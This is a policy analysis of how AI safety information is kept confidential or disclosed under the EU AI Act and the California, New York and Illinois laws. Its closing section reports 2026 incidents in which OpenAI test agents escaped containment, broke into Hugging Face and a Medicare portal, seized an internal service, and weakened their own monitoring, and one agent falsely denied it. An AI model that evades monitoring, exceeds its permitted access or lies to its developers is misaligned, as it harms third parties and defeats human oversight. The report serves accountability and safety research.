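artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78* gives the text of the AI Act's confidentiality rule. The Commission, and everyone else who helps to apply the Act, must protect trade secrets, investigations, public and national security, legal proceedings and classified information. They may request only data that is strictly necessary. They must also protect it with "adequate and effective" cybersecurity and delete it once they no longer need it. The article has applied since 2 August 2025, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*.

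According to *Recital 167*, the rule is meant to make cooperation "trustful and constructive". A company that expected its Model Report to leak would write a more guarded one.

Article 78 doesn't make everything in the AI Office's files secret. It requires confidentiality "in accordance with Union or national law", and EU law includes Regulation 1049/2001. Under that regulation, any EU citizen or resident can request documents the Commission holds, including those it received from companies. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would undermine public security. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. If only part of a document is sensitive, the Commission should release the rest. People who disagree with a refusal can go to the European Ombudsman or the EU's courts.

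A request for a Model Report would probably fail for the description of safeguards, but might succeed for the less sensitive parts. The courts have let the Commission presume that whole categories of documents, such as its cartel files, are confidential. But in 2020 the Court of Justice upheld a decision by the European Medicines Agency to release most of a company's report on a drug trial, and ruled that the agency did not have to presume the report was confidential. It is uncertain which precedent would apply to a Model Report. The drug trial report is the better comparison in one respect, since companies submit both kinds of report to show that a product is safe enough to use.

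The Commission has stricter rules for secrecy claims in cases that could lead to a fine. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) lets it require a company to justify each claim that something is a business secret, supply a version with the secrets clearly blacked out, and briefly describe each redacted item. If the company doesn't comply, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. It can also overrule a claim if there is an overriding interest in disclosure, but it must first give the company a week to object.

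Rules like these would have helped readers of Anthropic's August risk report, who couldn't tell which security measures had hidden caveats. But the regulation's main purpose is to let an accused company see the evidence against it, and it doesn't require the Commission to apply the same process to public summaries.

### The AI Office's files as a target

Someone who broke into the AI Office's files could learn about the safeguards of several companies at once. The Justice Department feared the same kind of "one-stop shopping" for information about American chemical plants. Model Reports describe the limitations of each safeguard and the company's defences against theft. The random samples from biological tests might contain dangerous information. Competitors and foreign governments would be interested in a company's plans for the next six months.

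Intruders have reached regulators' files before. Hackers stole documents about COVID-19 vaccines from the European Medicines Agency, which announced the breach in December 2020. They later put some of the documents online, including emails they had altered in ways that could damage trust in the vaccines. In 2024 the American cybersecurity agency CISA warned chemical companies that an intruder might have reached their security plans and vulnerability assessments, although it found no evidence that anyone had taken them.

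The AI Office has several ways to protect confidential information. Companies deliver Model Reports through a secure channel that the AI Office specifies, unless the report is already public. Outside experts who test models for the Commission must maintain security protocols, and the Commission can end their appointment if they don't. The most detailed records, such as a full description of a model's design, stay with the company unless the AI Office asks for them. Measure 10.1 requires the company to keep these records for at least ten years, so the AI Office can delete its copies without permanently losing the evidence.

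An outsider still can't tell from these rules how secure the files are. Under Measure 6.1, a company must specify which attackers its security is meant to stop. These include criminal groups roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Article 78 requires only that the regulator's security be adequate and effective. The Code requires companies to tell the AI Office which attackers they plan for, and the Office could publicly state the same about itself without describing its defences.

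The regulator could also hold fewer documents. Where police or immigration authorities build their own high-risk AI systems, Article 78 keeps the technical documents on those authorities' premises, and only inspectors with the right security clearance can read them. The same approach would suit the biological threat models. Measure 7.7 requires companies to give "access" to the Model Report, which arguably allows this. But inspectors would find it harder to compare companies or go back to a report after an incident, and for most of a Model Report the extra security probably isn't worth that loss.

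### Enforcement since August 2026

Companies have had to follow the Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand information, evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In an evaluation, the Commission can ask for a model's weights, its source code and every level of access the company's employees have. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators did. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before opening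 formal proceedings, if there is initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage.

This is potentially more access than METR's team has at Anthropic, and it doesn't require the company's consent. It also makes the Model Report more credible, because a company that leaves something out has to consider that the regulator could inspect the model.

The uses of these powers reported by early December 2026 were all requests for information. The AI Office sent the first on 24 August, with extra questions for companies whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, confirmed the requests but did not name the recipients. She said some developers received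 none because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Such dialogue may be efficient, but the public learns even less about it than about a formal request.

In September a Commission spokesman said it was "high time" for AI companies to get their advanced models under control. He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

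In October Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests for information after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the report, saying that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily but the AI Office judged them insufficient. Virkkunen said that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research places testing outside the Commission's authority. If they are right, the regulator may have the least power over models during testing, when outsiders also know least about them.

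### Scrutiny of the regulator

Buhl and colleagues warned that outsiders may be unable to tell whether a regulator reviews safety cases properly. The Code has this problem because, although it tells companies in detail what to send and when, it doesn't require the AI Office to announce that it has read a report or found it convincing. If the AI Office says nothing about a model, it may have studied the report and been satisfied, or it may have read as little of it as QinetiQ read of the Nimrod reports.

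The AI Office may not have enough people to review long technical reports from several companies. When the experts who drafted the chapter finished, they praised the office's staff but warned that there were too few of them and that urgent deadlines took up their time. They wanted 100 people in its AI safety unit. Before the enforcement powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

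However, the AI Office found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary documents insufficient, which suggests that someone read them critically. The public learned of this only because journalists found out. The finding also came after incidents that had made both companies an obvious priority, so it is weak evidence of how the AI Office treats a routine Model Report from a company that hasn't been in the news.

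The AI Office can answer the criticism by publishing its criteria and decisions, as Buhl and colleagues recommend, and it has begun with the criteria. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the Code's rules on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk, and includes a detailed checklist. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about the qualifications and independence that outside testers need. Equivalent guidance on Measure 7.2 would be more valuable because it would show readers what the AI Office considers a good enough argument that a model is safe.

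Decisions are harder to publish, because most Model Reports will probably never lead to proceedings. If the Commission opens proceedings and finds no grounds for a fine, it must close them with a formal decision, and it can ask the company which parts are confidential so that an edited version can be published. For reports that never lead to proceedings, the AI Office could release the number and subjects of the issues still open, as British nuclear regulators did for the EPR reactor. It could also publish how many questions its staff sent back about each report and the dates on which they read it, so that a journalist could ask why a report had gone unread for two months.

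The Act also provides a possible auditor in the AI Office's Scientific Panel, which has 60 independent experts, most of them academics. The European Commission publishes their declarations of interest. If a simple majority agrees, the panel can issue an alert about a model, which allows the Commission to request information and evaluate the model (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*). The members have signed confidentiality declarations, so they can't tell the public what they read. But the AI Office could give them a random sample of Model Reports with its staff's notes, and publish their opinion of how well the staff had reviewed them.

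## California, New York and Illinois: public frameworks and confidential summaries

American states divide safety information between the public and regulators differently from the EU. California requires a public report on every new frontier model, while the EU Code calls for a public summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce risk. But California has no equivalent of the EU's Model Report. The state receives confidential summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally, along with reports of serious incidents, and must otherwise rely on public documents.

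The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, but these don't require companies to have a safety framework until 2027 and 2028 respectively. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws, which all rely on published safety frameworks, other transparency duties and incident reporting.

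### The California Report

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader AI safety bill in 2024 and asked a group of experts to develop an alternative. The result, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), proposes a "trust but verify" approach. Companies would manage the risks of their own models, because they have much of the expertise, but would be expected to disclose evidence that others can check.

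The California Report distinguishes general facts about risk, which companies can publish, from commercial detail, which they can give to the government. This gives the public more than Kolt and colleagues' proposal, which left the public out. The report also warns that private reporting alone invites "transparency washing". A company could gain a reputation for openness by saying that it reports to the government, while the public learned nothing about its models.

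SB 53 follows this reasoning more closely for released models than for internal ones. A company must publish its method for assessing the risk from internal use, but it sends the results only to the state. The California Legislature's analysis from September 2025 shows that late amendments made these assessments confidential, and describes the bill's approach as "very light-touch".

### What developers have to write

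Under SB 53, a frontier model is a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model, or started to, and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Most of the law's duties apply only to large developers.

| Document | Who writes it | Recipient | Deadline |
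|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | The public | Review it at least once a year; publish material changes, with a justification, within 30 days |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers; large ones must summarise risk assessments | The public | Before or on the release of a new or substantially modified model |
| Summary of risk from internal use | Large developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
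| Incident report | All frontier developers | The Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Within 15 days of discovery; if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, a suitable authority must hear within 24 hours |

The framework has to cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risk that a model used internally will get around the company's oversight. The law doesn't set the thresholds, but it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a specified kind. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a much higher bar for severe harm. The duty to justify material changes should make it harder for a company to loosen its policy quietly, although the company initially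 decides which changes are material.

The transparency report includes basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and anything else they did to follow their frameworks. A system card that contains all this meets the requirement. The law doesn't specify how detailed the summaries must be, so a company could probably comply with far less detail than the GPT-6 Astra card contains.

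In 2025, Google published the Gemini 2.5 Pro card after people had started using the model. SB 53 would now forbid this for any model above the computing threshold, because letting the public use a preview counts as deployment. OpenAI said it published no report for GPT-4.1 because the model was not a frontier model. That claim would now be judged by the legal definition instead of the company's own, though outsiders would still struggle to check it, since companies rarely disclose how much computing power they used.

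The confidential summaries cover "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but SB 53 doesn't specify what they must contain. The Office of Emergency Services must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. It must also review companies' incident reports, but the law doesn't require it to review the summaries.

Critical safety incidents include any harm that results from a catastrophic risk. Unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model also count, but only if someone dies or is injured. The last kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. A developer therefore would not have to report the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident unless it led to serious harm. The OpenAI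 incidents of 2026 raised doubts about these limits and prompted proposals to amend the law.

### False statements and penalties

Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The wording doesn't limit the ban to published documents, so it appears to cover the confidential summaries and incident reports too. A company has a defence if its statement was reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith.

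The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The same maximum applies to a company that fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. The penalty clause mentions only large developers, so a smaller company that lied about its model would break the law without facing this fine.

According to the legislative analysis, a late amendment cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Even for a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, whereas the EU can fine companies up to 3%. A company might worry more about a lawsuit than the fine, because a lawsuit could bring internal documents into court.

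But the Attorney General first needs a reason to sue. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Newsom himself said the bill "does a little, not enough".

### Redactions

A developer can redact a document it publishes under SB 53 if this is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. These are the only reasons the law permits, so a developer can't redact something just because it is embarrassing. Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's framework, by contrast, give their permitted reasons only as examples. However, unlike the Seoul commitment, SB 53 does not require a company to weigh a trade secret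 against the benefit of disclosure.

The developer must also describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects. It must keep the unredacted text for five years. The law is stricter than OpenAI's framework on both points.

If a developer keeps the full text, the Attorney General could check a redaction during an investigation. Until then, perhaps nobody outside the company will compare the redacted and full versions, because SB 53 doesn't require developers to send the state an unredacted framework or transparency report. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, routinely receives unredacted versions.

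The rules on redaction also do little about omissions, because the transparency report consists of summaries and a company can leave out an awkward detail without redacting anything. The ban on misleading statements offers better protection. If a transparency report summarised a staff survey and counted a missing answer as a no, as METR found Anthropic had done in a risk report, a court might have to decide whether that was material and whether the company had acted reasonably.

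### Public records requests

The California Public Records Act normally lets people request documents held by the state's government, but SB 53 exempts incident reports, reports on internal use and reports from whistleblowers. The state constitution requires lawmakers to justify such limits. The Legislature said that publishing these documents could endanger people or make an incident harder to deal with.

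That is a good reason to withhold an account of a weakness the company hasn't fixed, but a poor reason to withhold the rest of the document, or to keep withholding the account years after the problem is fixed. The exemption has no expiry date and does not require the state to release harmless passages. The EU's rules on access to documents, by contrast, allow for partial release.

The public will get some information about incidents from an annual report that the Office of Emergency Services must send to lawmakers and the governor from 1 January 2027. The information will be anonymised and aggregated. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so it will be hard to describe an incident in enough detail to be useful without identifying the company. The report does not have to cover the summaries of risk from internal use.

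### New York

New York lawmakers rewrote the state's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* to align with California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original version would have let the state's Attorney General see the unredacted safety protocol, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains, but the final act does not.

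New York's law gives a new office in the Department of Financial Services the power to write rules. The office can consider requiring companies to send it their frameworks and to report or publish more, including information after an incident. New York may therefore not need another law to get some of the access that lawmakers removed.

The New York office also has more control over the confidential summaries. A company that wants to send them less often than every three months needs the office's agreement, whereas in California it only has to set a reasonable schedule and inform the state in writing. New York's office can share the summaries with other government bodies, and its annual report can include anything it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The office could use the report to tell the public in general terms what companies report about internal use, provided this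 doesn't compromise trade secrets or security.

Large developers pay the office's costs, which may help it avoid the staff shortages that the AI Office's advisers complained about. They must also file a statement of their ownership and contact details before operating a frontier model in the state. The office publishes a list of the companies that have filed, so the public can see which ones accept that the law covers them.

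### The Illinois audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, note that Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of these developers. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, to give the new auditing profession time to grow. The enacted version does not require audits.

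From 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an auditor every year. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the work, including the unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can make the auditor read them on its premises and can restrict copying and even note-taking, which is allowed in the reading rooms for American chemical plants.

The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's main requirements, explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The report must also describe how the auditor worked and what kind of information it reviewed, and disclose conflicts of interest. Outsiders needed to know much of this about QinetiQ's work on the Nimrod. The developer must publish a short summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

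The state gets only the redacted copy too. The developer redacts it on the same grounds that California allows, and the audit provisions don't let the Attorney General demand the full report. Yet the act exempts unredacted audit reports that the state holds from records requests, so lawmakers must have expected the state to obtain one, perhaps in an investigation.

The auditor checks whether the developer complied with its obligations, including its own framework, but not whether the framework is good enough. Haddon-Cave criticised military audits for a similar fault. A company with a weak framework could pass every year while its models became more dangerous. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, although neither is allowed to have a financial interest in the other and payment can't depend on the result.

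| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Detail in the framework | How the developer "approaches" each subject | "In detail", how it "handles" each subject | How it "approaches" each subject |
| Incident reports, in confidence | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that one occurred | 72 hours after it has good reason to believe that one occurred |
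| Independent audit | None | None | Annual, with a redacted report for the public and the state |
| Exempt from records requests | Incident reports, internal-use reports, whistleblowers' reports | Incident reports and internal-use reports | As in California, plus auditors' papers and unredacted audit reports |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
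| First official annual report | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

### Whistleblowers

Employees may be the only people outside management who can compare a confidential summary with the facts. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to silence or punish a "covered employee" who reports certain problems. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

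The protection covers reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. It doesn't cover reports to journalists or to the Office of Emergency Services, though an employee might well want to tell the office that a summary it had received was false. Illinois also protects reports to its equivalent agency.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and give the employee who made a report monthly updates on the investigation. Every quarter, they must share the reports with directors and officers, except anyone a report accuses. If an employee sues and shows that speaking up contributed to a punishment, the company must meet a demanding standard by proving with clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee anyway.

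Critics object that the law's whistleblower protections cover too few people. They cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who trains models and notices the same problem as the safety team may not qualify. Lawmakers removed contractors from the bill in late amendments. When Anthropic's biological classifiers were not running on its contractor platforms, a contractor might have noticed the model answering questions it should have refused, but the law would not have protected them for reporting it.

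SB 53 leaves in place California's general whistleblower statute, which lets employees outside the safety team report violations of the law. But a company can follow its framework and still release a dangerous model. An engineer outside the safety team who warned about that danger might have no violation to report, and so less protection than safety staff.

New York's act has no section on whistleblowers, so employees there must rely on the state's general employment law. The Illinois act closely follows California's but contains an apparent drafting error. It exempts whistleblowers' reports "made under Section 30" from records requests, but the protections are in Section 20, and Section 30 covers something else. A court would probably read the exemption as lawmakers intended, but employees deciding whether to come forward should not have to depend on that.

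### Federal law

President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 tried to discourage state regulation of AI by threatening to withhold federal funding from states whose laws conflict with national policy. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* credits the order with rolling back or narrowing legislation in several states, including Colorado and Texas, but finds that it did not stop the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Michigan and Massachusetts have similar bills, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

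In June 2026, the Associated Press reported that Congress had stalled on a federal AI law (Levy, 2026, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*). That month, a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives circulated a draft, the Great American AI Act, that would write the three states' approach into federal law and add to it. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so an act of Congress could replace California's duties with stronger or weaker ones.

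Even without overriding state laws, federal rules could change who receives incident reports. If California decides that a federal reporting scheme is at least as strict as its own, a company can follow the federal scheme instead and might no longer have to tell the state about incidents. New York would still require companies to send it a copy of each report. Illinois would accept a federal scheme only if that scheme also required independent audits.

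### The first year

The most visible result in 2026 was fuller frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published and updated their frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. But it concluded that the frameworks "have weak teeth" because some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear account of who makes decisions.

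SB 53 may encourage some of this vagueness, because a company can face a penalty for breaking its own framework, and a promise to take "appropriate" measures is harder to break than a specific one. A company can reduce this risk by keeping a separate document to comply with the law. Anthropic uses a compliance framework for SB 53 and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, and OpenAI has its Frontier Governance Framework alongside the Preparedness Framework. California could probably penalise Anthropic for breaking the compliance framework, but not for skipping an outside review that only the voluntary policy promised. But if Anthropic falsely claimed to have had the review, that could be an unlawful statement about how it manages risk.

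The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published the first full study of how to implement SB 53 in November. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the law as a way to gather evidence for later policies, since acting too early could entrench bad rules and waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. They expect early choices about how detailed frameworks should be, which companies the law should cover and how officials should sort incident information to shape how California manages risk for years.

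The Attorney General can enforce a framework only if it is specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company followed it. A company could state which tests it will run, how often, and who can stop a release, without explaining how its classifiers work. New York requires companies to describe their practices "in detail", which gives regulators a basis for demanding this level of specificity. California's wording is weaker, but its duty to "comply with" the framework means little if the framework contains nothing that a company could fail to do.

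It is too early to judge the confidential half of the system. The first official reports are not due until January 2027, so outsiders have little evidence about how many incidents companies reported or whether anyone questioned a summary of internal risk. The state seems to be gaining some expertise, as one of the Carnegie study's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services. But another writer has joined Anthropic and one of the study's advisers has joined OpenAI, so the state is competing for experts with the companies whose reports it receives.

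The Carnegie study calls SB 53 a critical first step but says California will need more capacity to evaluate models. By November 2026, models had exploited unknown software flaws and entered outside databases without permission. The study urges the state to make sure companies tell the government enough about serious incidents.

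## The OpenAI incidents of 2026: who was told what, and when

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training or testing got past controls meant to contain them, and some broke into other organisations' computer systems. The public learned about this gradually, from OpenAI, METR, state governments and the press. The best-documented case is the July break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack software. OpenAI had turned off some of their safeguards so that the test would show their full ability.

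### What OpenAI's staff knew

OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August, gives the fullest account of what its staff knew. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and noticed some internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a run of ExploitGym whose agents were using a message board, but the on-call team advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. After another alert on 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, tightened its controls and told the software's developer about a flaw. It restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the events that led to the break-in began the next day.

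OpenAI writes that the message board and its significance were not apparent at that point to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. The information was inside OpenAI but had not reached them, so a regulator who had read everything they had read by early July might still not have known about the message board. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

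Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. By OpenAI's account, it detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, concluded the next day that its agents were probably responsible and informed Hugging Face, then told the public on 21 July. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, however, OpenAI claims to have learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The two versions therefore differ on whether OpenAI's own monitoring found the problem. In both, OpenAI did not know about the break-in until about a week after it happened, which Fortune (2026) listed among the main findings.

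OpenAI published quickly once it knew what had happened, and most of the delay was in noticing. Two days after the announcement, Anthropic began searching its own test records and found incidents going back to April. Anthropic might not have looked if OpenAI had told only a regulator, in confidence.

### Later disclosures

Other cases took longer to come out. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay could mean that OpenAI knew and kept quiet, in which case a duty to report incidents promptly would help, or that it took most of that time to notice, in which case only better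 monitoring would.

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). On 20 October it described two more recent cases, in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these cases before it could explain them, because a full explanation may take a long time.

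The published cases were only part of the total. OpenAI told the California Attorney General that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which the public learned from the state's lawsuit in November. That figure may not be comparable to the number of published cases, since one case could involve several losses of control, but there are probably still dozens of incidents the public hasn't heard about.

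Other facts came from the press. In the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), state attorneys general quoted reports of disconnected monitoring systems in earlier tests and of employees struggling to keep up with the amount of data.

| Fact | Who had it first | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Staff let a test continue after the alert of 27 June | OpenAI | OpenAI's report, 26 August |
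| Some earlier tests had disconnected monitoring | Apparently people at OpenAI | Press reports, by early August |
| About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face | METR, from OpenAI's records | METR's report, 26 August |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times | OpenAI, then California's Attorney General, without full details | The lawsuit, 16 November |

### METR's investigation

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let METR investigate how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on the same day as OpenAI's report. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts, which OpenAI told them were unredacted. They also spoke with nine OpenAI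 researchers. They could not run the internal model responsible for most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated it.

METR found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 attacked Hugging Face. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that people had believed only one or two agents were responsible. The confusion may have arisen because the attack involved two models, and a single model can run as hundreds of agents.

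METR originally planned to stay for two days. OpenAI first gave it about 285 transcripts, which the company had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR noted gaps in its drafts, OpenAI invited it back twice and supplied a much larger set from a broader search. METR then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace who had written them. It concluded that the agents in its data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Other reviewers could copy this check, because a reviewer who sees only what a company has selected can't easily tell what is missing.

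METR had generous access, but its investigation was narrow. OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions about the models, the agents' conduct and the test. METR could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. The scope also excluded the events of May and whether the incident was part of a broader pattern. METR therefore checked what the agents had done but not what the staff had known. The only account of what the staff knew is OpenAI's report, which METR did not see before publication.

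OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from METR's text. METR's private report to the company contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 for publication, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI removed context about how it had trained and used the internal model, citing intellectual property. METR marked these changes and wrote that, apart from the redactions it noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone, and METR made some edits in response.

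METR knew that its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and it acknowledged that this concern affected its judgement calls in drafting and redaction. It still stood by its conclusions.

A further weakness was that three people could not read so much material, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that these agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR could not rule out that the agents doing the analysis had deliberately misled it.

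### OpenAI's earlier assurances

According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI had repeatedly assured the public before the break-in that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that the state alleges the company failed to set up the continuous monitoring that its own Preparedness Framework called for. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company's agents spent days attacking another company before anyone at OpenAI realised, which supports at least part of this criticism.

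The alerts of 27 June and 5 July show that OpenAI had some monitoring. In September, its system card for GPT-6 Astra described monitors that alert people who can stop the work. Roughly that happened on 27 June, but the people who got the alert advised against stopping. A promise of monitoring is worth much less without a rule about what staff must do after an alert. A company could publish such a rule without giving attackers much help.

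System cards could not have filled this gap, because companies write them for models they release. METR estimated that about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available, but OpenAI had turned off its cybersecurity classifiers for the test. An accurate system card for the public version could still leave readers unaware of the risk of testing the model without those classifiers.

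The Preparedness Framework has a similar gap, because it requires safeguards during development only for Critical models. Even if a model could hack into another company, OpenAI might not have to apply these safeguards until it decided that the model might be Critical.

OpenAI wrote in the Astra card that the model evaded monitoring mostly when the company had told it to. The October cases also make that less reassuring, because the agents weakened the monitoring after routine instructions. Whichever models those agents were running on, OpenAI can no longer assume that such behaviour appears only on request.

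### The gap in SB 53

California officials said the Hugging Face break-in fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law counts a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, and this one apparently injured nobody.

The break-in comes closest to the category of a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. METR found that some agents had tried to hide what they were doing, and ExploitGym tests hacking, not deception. But the deception must also materially increase catastrophic risk, and a company could argue that an attack on a website for AI models falls far short of that.

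The EU Code may have been stricter. It gives signatories five days to report a model's involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach, and GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market. Any such report would be confidential, so the public might not have learned more.

In August 2026 OpenAI became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It would define such incidents as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development. In August 2025, by contrast, OpenAI urged California to treat developers as compliant if they signed the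 EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

OpenAI's definition would cover the Hugging Face break-in, and perhaps the Medicare one, because it doesn't require anyone to be hurt. But it covers only attacks on third parties, so it would leave out the agents that took control of OpenAI's internal service in June, and apparently the agents that weakened its monitoring. Those incidents are at least as relevant to whether a developer can control its models. A developer could reasonably object to filing an urgent report on every internal fault, but it could include the serious ones in the confidential summaries it already sends the state every three months.

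Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier and broader bill, instead of vetoing it in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to report within 72 hours if a model acted autonomously without a user's request and this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. But the state and the company could have disagreed about whether an attack on Hugging Face increased that risk, so the bill might not have covered this case either.

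### California's lawsuit

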